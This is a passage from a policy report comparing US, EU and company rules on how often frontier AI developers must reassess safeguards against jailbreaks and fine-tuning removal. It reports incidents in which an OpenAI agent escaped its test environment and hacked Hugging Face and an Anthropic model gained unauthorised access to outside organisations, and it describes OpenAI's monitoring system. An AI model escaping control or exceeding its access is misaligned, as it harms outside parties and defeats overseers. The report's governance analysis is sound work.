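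Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest such framework in the country so far. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

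California's choices will affect how the other laws develop. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, makes this point about the United States as a whole and about other countries. If California interpreted "material modification" narrowly, for example, developers could readily argue that the identical phrase in New York's law should be read the same way. California may also add to its own requirements. Lawmakers introduced several AI bills in December 2026, on the first day of the new legislative session, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). One would station independent safety auditors inside frontier developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

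### What Congress is considering

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

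The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, but they have not formally introduced it. Maloy is a Republican, so the act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the developer released it or used it internally. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release.

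Deployment is therefore the main trigger for testing. The Secretary could still use an emergency power once a model is on the market. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, presents this power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Evaluators who worked at the company all year would also be well placed to notice a failing safeguard. The government's standards would probably determine whether anyone had to retest safeguards on a schedule.

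The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models grow more capable. SB 1047 would instead have required developers to recheck safeguards as models improved. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would begin almost at once. Eighteen months is a long wait for a rule about safeguards, which can change quickly. Anthropic added a classifier and then relaxed its biology blocks in the first three months after Fable 5's launch.

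Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models instead of government staff. Licensing would suit periodic reassessment because a regulator can make a licence expire or attach conditions to it. However, the approval that Hashim and colleagues describe comes before release.

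The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released earlier in 2026. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists Obernolte as the sponsor. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally on it.

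Under the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Those requirements could have included a schedule for retesting safeguards. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, large developers would have needed outside certification that they complied with a framework of their choice, and the very largest would also have needed a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. SB 53 does not require anyone to make that second judgement, so a developer can comply fully with a poor framework.

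The July FRONTIER Act also defined incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of weights and loss of control would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt, but the definition did not cover users bypassing a safeguard. The Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend deployment or further development of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

In September, senators were negotiating a different approach that would give AI developers a "duty of care" and let the Commerce Secretary request proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Of the federal ideas, this comes closest to the effort that SB 1047 would have required. A developer that had not tested its safeguards since launch would have had little to show the Secretary, and the request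 could presumably have come at any time. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) described a narrower Senate measure later that month, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

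### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure laws can point to the New York Legislature's finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. A disclosure law can make them all cover the same topics, forbid misleading claims, and let customers and journalists see that one company retests every quarter while another makes no commitment. It also avoids fixing a specific test in statute. Attackers find new methods every few months, so a law that required developers to resist the jailbreaks of 2024 would by now be easy to satisfy and would protect very little.

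Disclosure requirements have also been easier to enact. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 signed SB 53, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes a statement in which he presented the law as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

Critics object that the companies still write the rules. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen other groups argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards set by the federal government. They also called for mandatory independent audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but the commitments are voluntary. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared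 SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. That result depends heavily on the choice of principles, and a law meant to secure disclosure was bound to score poorly on some of them.

The critics have the better argument on reevaluation, because the state laws require developers to disclose little about it. The public learns what a developer plans to do and gets a summary of its assessments at launch. Nine months later, when the safeguards may be failing, the developer need not have tested them again or reported a bypass that has caused no harm.

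As an alternative to licensing, a state could keep its disclosure law but require each yearly review to include the date and results of the latest attack on the safeguards. It could also add a duty to report serious bypasses before anyone is hurt. That duty would need a threshold, since testers have collected tens of thousands of successful attacks, too many for any office to usefully read. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE bill set a workable threshold by requiring that the failure demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm.

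| Instrument and status | What it reviews | Interval | Triggers | Does it name bypass or removal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | The framework | Yearly; summaries on internal use every three months | New or substantially modified model, for a transparency report | By the model, yes; by users, no, apart from unauthorised changes to weights |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | The framework | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53; the new office may add reporting rules | Same as SB 53 |
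| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model, against government standards | Left largely to the standards | Internal or public deployment; emergency | Depends on the standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | The model, for a licence | Approval before release | Release | Depends on the licensing rules |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, since revised) | The framework; for the largest developers, safety practices too | Left largely to the regulator | New model; imminent catastrophic risk | In the July text, by the model only |
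| Senate duty of care (under negotiation in September 2026) | The developer's reasonable steps to prevent harm | None reported | A request from the Commerce Secretary | None reported |

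## What does European Union law require?

European Union law requires developers of the most advanced models to keep assessing and reducing serious risks after release. It comes closer than any American law in force to the duty in SB 1047's early drafts. Most of these developers have also signed a code of practice that requires their safeguards to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove refusals by fine-tuning.

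### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The duty is in Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. It applies to "providers", the Act's word for developers, of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher.

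The summary in *Article 55*, from INNOQ's online edition of the Act, lists four duties. A provider must evaluate its model, which includes attacking it and documenting the results; assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The duty to assess and mitigate risks continues after release because it covers use, but Article 55 sets no interval for reassessment and does not mention jailbreaks.

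Those details are in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Nine independent experts led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part relevant here. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request, and a provider that followed one would be legally presumed to comply, to the extent that the standard covers the provider's duties. The Code offers less protection, since *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

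A developer that did not sign still has all four duties. Under the European Union's *Article 55*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In practice, it has to design its own process and persuade the Commission that this process works as well as the one signatories follow. The Commission can compare the two, so a developer that never retested its safeguards after release would struggle to persuade it.

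### The reassessment cycle

The cycle begins with light evaluations, which can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. Signatories run them at trigger points of their own choosing, which they must describe and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, an expansion to a wider group of users, or a change in the tools or computing power available to the model.

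After release, developers monitor how the model behaves and what people do with it. The Code suggests paying outsiders who find flaws (bug bounties), watching public forums, and collecting reports of people breaking the model's rules of use. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

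If a light evaluation, monitoring or an incident suggests a problem, the developer looks more closely. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still sound.

The developer must complete a full assessment before release. It must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its explanation would no longer hold if someone found a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons.

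The developer has to repeat the full assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been "materially undermined". Besides the conditions in the report, the Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's abilities, such as from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products;
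- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- a development that shows the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or a much better way of testing.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish them within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The developer must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of final internal approval.

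Two scheduled reviews supplement these triggers. At least every 12 months from the model's release, the developer assesses whether its framework as a whole is adequate and whether the company has followed it. California's yearly review does not expressly require the second check. A developer must assess its framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, has materially weakened.

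For models among its most capable on the market, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. There are three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it can access have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed reference model for every systemic risk identified.

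The last exception applies only if the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The model must also have no known difference in safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

The exception for unchanged models is harder to defend, because a safeguard can weaken while the model stays the same, and the scheduled update would then not be due. The AI Office could argue that a newly discovered weakness counts as a change, since the Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" in the same group of risk sources as access to tools, but that reading is strained. More probably, the developer would have to notice the problem through monitoring and treat it as a trigger for an update.

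### Where bypass and removal come in

The Code first addresses circumvention in its rules on how developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", which covers both bypass and removal. A developer therefore has to consider how much harm could follow if its classifiers failed, and include that in the margin. It cannot justify a release by assuming that they will always work.

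Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. They must also suit the way the developer releases the model, so an output filter that is adequate for a hosted model would not be enough for an open-weight one.

The word "sufficiently" makes this standard less absolute than SB 1047's "cannot". Safeguards must be strong enough to keep the risk acceptable, so one successful jailbreak does not automatically put a developer in breach. But a careful process alone is not enough, because a developer that tested diligently and found its safeguards inadequate could not carry on as before.

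An appendix on evaluations requires developers to test their safeguards under attack. The more their case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. Developers must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely the safeguards' effectiveness is to change. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable requirement.

Weakened safeguards can also trigger a new review. Measure 1.3 lists safeguards becoming "materially less effective" as a ground for an early framework assessment. Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to cover material changes in the risk landscape, such as information about how well safeguards work. Measure 7.6, which sets out when the report must be updated, does not list weakened safeguards by name, but a serious bypass would still require an update if it undermined the developer's explanation of why the risk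 was acceptable.

### Why the security commitments end when weights are public

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect a model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It applies until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Published weights need no protection from theft because anyone can download them. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, since a thief would gain little by taking it.

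The other commitments continue after publication. The developer must still keep the risk acceptable, and its safeguards must suit a release in which strangers can fine-tune the model on their own computers. This makes the assessment before publication especially important, because the Code's later remedies of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model cannot reach downloaded copies. The Code suggests staged access as a safeguard, including keeping the weights private at first. (Someone who modifies a model extensively can become a provider under separate EU rules.)

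### One model through its first year

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 1 January and hosts it on its own servers. On 15 February it gives the model a tool for running code on the internet. On 10 April a user publishes a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with chemical weapons.

| Date | Event | What the developer owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 18 December | Preparation | A framework with final internal approval, at least two weeks before release |
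| 1 January | Release | A completed full assessment, and a Model Report to the AI Office |
| 15 February | New tool | A new full assessment and an updated report, both finished before the tool goes live |
| 10 April | Jailbreak published | Measures to make the risk acceptable again; a full assessment and updated report within a reasonable time; probably an early framework assessment |
| Six months after the latest report | Scheduled update | Another updated report, unless an exception applies |
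| 1 January, a year after release | Anniversary | A framework assessment, at the latest |

If the AI Office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver a full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay.

The February entry assumes that the tool materially changes what the model can do. A tool for running code online surely would, though a calculator probably would not. The developer could reuse its earlier review of the training data, but it should attack the safeguards again with the tool connected, because a filter that worked on written answers might miss something harmful in the code the model runs.

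The developer's obligations in April are more open to argument. If it told the AI Office in January that its classifiers would stop people from getting help with chemical weapons, the universal jailbreak has disproved that claim, and the developer must carry out a full assessment. If it instead showed that the model was too weak at chemistry to be useful, the jailbreak might change very little. The developer could then argue that it need not update its report because the bypass made little serious harm possible, which is similar to how Anthropic defended Fable 5.

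The developer has a "reasonable" time to write the report, but it may not leave a dangerous model running in the meantime. Measure 4.2 allows a developer to keep a model on the market only if its risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer would have to restrict or withdraw the model, or fix the safeguard, and then assess the risk again. It could probably switch on a new classifier before finishing the updated report, because the jailbreak, not the classifier, triggered the update. The Code does not explicitly settle this, but requiring the report first would delay an urgent repair.

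A jailbreak that has hurt nobody is probably a near miss at most. If someone used it to cause serious harm, the developer would have to report the incident within a set time of learning that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Even if nobody is hurt, the AI Office should learn of an important jailbreak from the updated Model Report. Under SB 53, a developer could lawfully leave the same event undisclosed.

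If the developer finishes its updated report at the end of April, the next scheduled report would be due at the end of October, assuming the six months run from the last report. The developer could skip the October report if the model had not changed since April.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those are not enough.

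The European Commission's procedural rules, the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), have been in force since 10 August. They let the Commission demand access to a model's weights and order a developer to turn off logging that would reveal how officials are testing the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures on preliminary evidence of a breach. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change considerably.

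The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients.

Incidents over the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific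 panel to discuss loss of control.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Without naming the companies, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The answers about monitoring should show whether developers can notice when a safeguard stops working.

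Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still being tested. The Code covers development both before and after release, but it is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it cannot extend the Commission's powers to activities that the Act excludes. The dispute concerns models that escape their developers' control. It matters less for jailbreaks of products that are clearly already on the market.

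Amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed several of the Act's dates in 2026 but did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by use, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

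### Too burdensome, or too lenient?

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, objecting that parts of it went far beyond the Act. The full reassessment is clearly open to that objection. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it normally requires independent evaluators as well as the company's own. A developer that wanted to add a powerful new tool every month could be testing almost continuously.

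Under the Code, only material changes require a full reassessment, developers can reuse work that is still valid, and small companies can submit less detailed reports. A month of testing seems reasonable before a developer gives one of the world's most capable models a significant new power.

The complaint is more persuasive for models well behind the frontier. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to show that their models do not pose systemic risk. Either change would address the problem without weakening the reevaluation cycle for the models that most need it.

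Other critics can fairly object that the Code leaves too much to developers. A signatory sets its own risk levels and trigger points, lists the conditions that would undermine its case, and is the first to judge whether a change is "material". If it leaves jailbreaks off its list, it can more easily justify doing nothing when one appears. The public may not be able to tell, because developers need only publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

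However, developers must justify these choices to a regulator. The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and can demand access to the model to verify both documents. The Code also requires methods that are at least "state of the art", so a developer cannot keep using an old test merely because its model still passes. Since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, the Office can reject a reassessment that formally satisfies the Code but omits an obvious weakness.

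The quality of that reply depends on whether the AI Office has enough people to read the reports and test the models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, while the Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI Safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* judges the Office significantly under-resourced. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. A failing safeguard is usually much less visible than a hack, so the AI Office will often depend on the developer to report it.

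## How often should safeguards be reassessed?

The developer of a frontier model should probably review its safeguards in full every three to six months, and again whenever it gives the model significant new abilities or learns of a serious bypass. Between reviews it should keep testing and monitoring. The yearly framework review in California and New York is too slow to be the main check, and the EU's six-monthly report would also be too slow without event-based triggers.

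### How much can change between reviews

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

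| Months between reviews | Calculation | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2^0.28 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 2^0.83 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 2^1.67 | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 2^3.33 | 10 times |

If the best models could handle an eight-hour task at one yearly review, they would handle an 80-hour task, or two working weeks, by the next. A developer would have to review at least every 3.6 months to keep growth in task length between reviews below a factor of two, and about every two months to keep it below 1.5.

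The time it takes to write up a review also adds to the age of its evidence. Anthropic's reports on its models' risks may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, a reader could be relying on seven-month-old evidence just before the next one appears, and time horizons would have grown by a factor of 3.8 over those seven months.

The growth rate is uncertain. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, when it used newer and harder tasks. Those figures imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, or sevenfold growth in a year instead of tenfold. Yearly reviews seem too infrequent at either rate.

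The table shows growth in capability, not risk. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. They also leave out the safeguards, the number of people who want to do harm, and the defences those people would meet. Harm can increase suddenly. Suppose an attack takes 30 hours of skilled work. A model that improves from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks is probably still no use to the attacker, but one that improves from ten-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks may be. Developers can also use stronger models to build better filters, so risk might fall while capability rises.

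METR's trend also follows the best models as new ones appear. A model already on the market does not become ten times more capable in a year unless its developer trains it further or someone connects it to better tools. However, attackers can use newer models against its safeguards. The doubling time therefore gives a rough idea of how soon evidence goes out of date, but it is a poor basis for deciding how strict the safeguards should be.

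In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network used in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

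The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what someone might do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. Still, a yearly review finished in March 2026 would have recorded that no model could beat even the easy network. The next review would have been due three months after the institute reported that a model had beaten the hardest one.

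### What dates, triggers and monitoring each miss

Scheduling reviews on fixed dates means nobody has to notice a problem to trigger one, and it makes a missed review obvious. But problems that arise between reviews can go unnoticed. If a jailbreak is equally likely to appear at any time, and only the scheduled review would find it, it would go unnoticed for an average of three months under a six-monthly schedule and six months under a yearly one. The Fable 5 jailbreak came to light within days of launch, too soon for any realistic schedule to help.

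Triggers deal with this better when the developer recognises what has happened. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after test results from the previous few days, the company could no longer rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the highest capability level in its framework. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. After further tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A six-monthly review might not have caught the change until the following year.

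However, a trigger based on capability depends on the developer's estimate of that capability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Because OpenAI had reserved its closest monitoring for the work it considered riskiest, this misjudgement left the model unmonitored as well as making it dangerous to test.

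Triggers can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose a developer reviews its safeguards only after an update that improves a model's performance by at least 25%. Five updates of 15% each would double performance (1.15^5 is about 2.0) without triggering a review. The developer can avoid this by measuring change since the last full review instead of since the last update.

Continuous monitoring closes some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system the company introduced after the Hugging Face incident. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning available to them. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert involves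 a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

That is far faster than any review, but it covers less. Monitoring can catch an attack in progress if the detectors recognise it. It cannot show whether the safeguards would stop an attack nobody has tried yet, or whether there are kinds of attack the detectors miss. OpenAI built this system mainly to watch models during training, testing and internal use, so it guards against the model more than against customers.

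For customers, the closer equivalent is continuous red-teaming, in which a developer keeps trying to defeat its own safeguards. Anthropic already pays outsiders who find jailbreaks through its bug bounty programme. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the programme's participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Unlike a panel of experts, automated attacks can run every day. But an automated system may still be built on its maker's assumptions about where to look, which is a good reason to keep paying outsiders.

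### What the company frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces company safety frameworks to an idea METR introduced in 2023. Early frameworks set numerical triggers, often based on "effective compute", a measure of training that counts improvements in efficiency as well as raw computing power. Several of those numbers no longer appear in the frameworks.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
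| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2023: a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months. 2024: fourfold, or six months of accumulated improvements after initial training | A report every three to six months; a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | 2023: every doubling of effective compute during training | A new or changed deployment that might cross a threshold without adequate safeguards; a decision every six months on whether to update the model's report |
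| Google DeepMind | 2024: a sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, now has the clearest schedule. Each Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released to the public and some it uses only internally, and discusses each model's safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must also disclose notable changes in safeguards since the last report, including temporary ones. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself.

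Neither of these triggers is the failure of a safeguard, so Anthropic would not owe an extra analysis under the policy if someone published a universal jailbreak for an existing model. It does commit to assess the threat of jailbreaks continually. Its plan for chemical and biological weapons also requires its classifiers to remain at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. This minimum prevents backsliding, but it does not rise as attackers improve. Anthropic expects to meet a higher standard, under which jailbreaks are hard to use reliably for long, but it declines to guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

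Of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs the company's own decisions, has the better list of triggers for reassessment. It covers new frontier models, unexpectedly large improvements from small updates, and significant changes in how customers can use an existing model. Its examples of such changes include enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights, the two changes that most increase users' power to remove safeguards. OpenAI must also review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, although the framework sets no schedule for looking for that evidence. The framework treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

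OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California and EU law, is looser in places. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests at trigger points, which is a weak commitment. The framework's rules for updating model reports closely follow the EU Code's, including an exception for models whose capabilities have not materially changed. A new jailbreak could require an update, but the framework's examples of reasons to update are further training, riskier uses and serious incidents.

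Frameworks go out of date too. When OpenAI published the current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Sixteen months later, Astra was at or near that level, and the update was still under way. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023. Before finishing the rewrite, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

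Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024, most recently in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That matters for timing because "throughout the model lifecycle" could mean every week or twice in two years, whereas an outsider could have checked whether the company had kept to its original three-month rule.

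xAI and Meta relied more on results than on dates in their 2025 frameworks. xAI's included a benchmark: its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. A number like this makes a useful alarm if the company keeps running the test and keeps the questions current. Meta's asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so the answer could change when another company released something similar. Since both companies must now review their frameworks yearly under California law, this wording may have changed.

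### When a rival releases a comparable model

A reassessment can also lead a developer to relax its safeguards in response to another company's release. The Preparedness Framework explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

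When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

Anthropic's approach has changed more fundamentally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only if it has a clear lead or every relevant competitor can already make such an argument. In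 the more likely case, where the race is close and some rivals are careless, it can decide for itself whether to delay.

Both companies start from the fact that the danger to the public depends on every available model. If anyone can get the same weapons advice from a rival, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm but still block legitimate researchers. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. These are serious arguments, because a safeguard achieves little if every attacker just switches to an equally capable model.

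They are a weaker reason to relax safeguards than they seem, though. A second unprotected model is rarely identical to the first. It may be better at one step of an attack, cheaper, or easier to use, and an attacker can combine the two. OpenAI's condition about overall risk addresses this in principle, but the company would be judging the effect of its own release while under pressure to compete. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival helps only if the rival has reasonable safeguards, because if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still keep the promise.

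The clause also sets no date or trigger for restoring the safeguards. If a rival repaired its model or withdrew it a month later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the reason for relaxing them would be gone. At a minimum, any such exception should expire unless the developer confirms that the other model is still available and still unprotected.

Anthropic's policy has better protections against misuse of the argument. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose the same risks. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it.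 A reassessment that considers competitors should look for safeguards to adopt as well as reasons to relax existing ones.

### Why nuclear plants and medicines can wait longer

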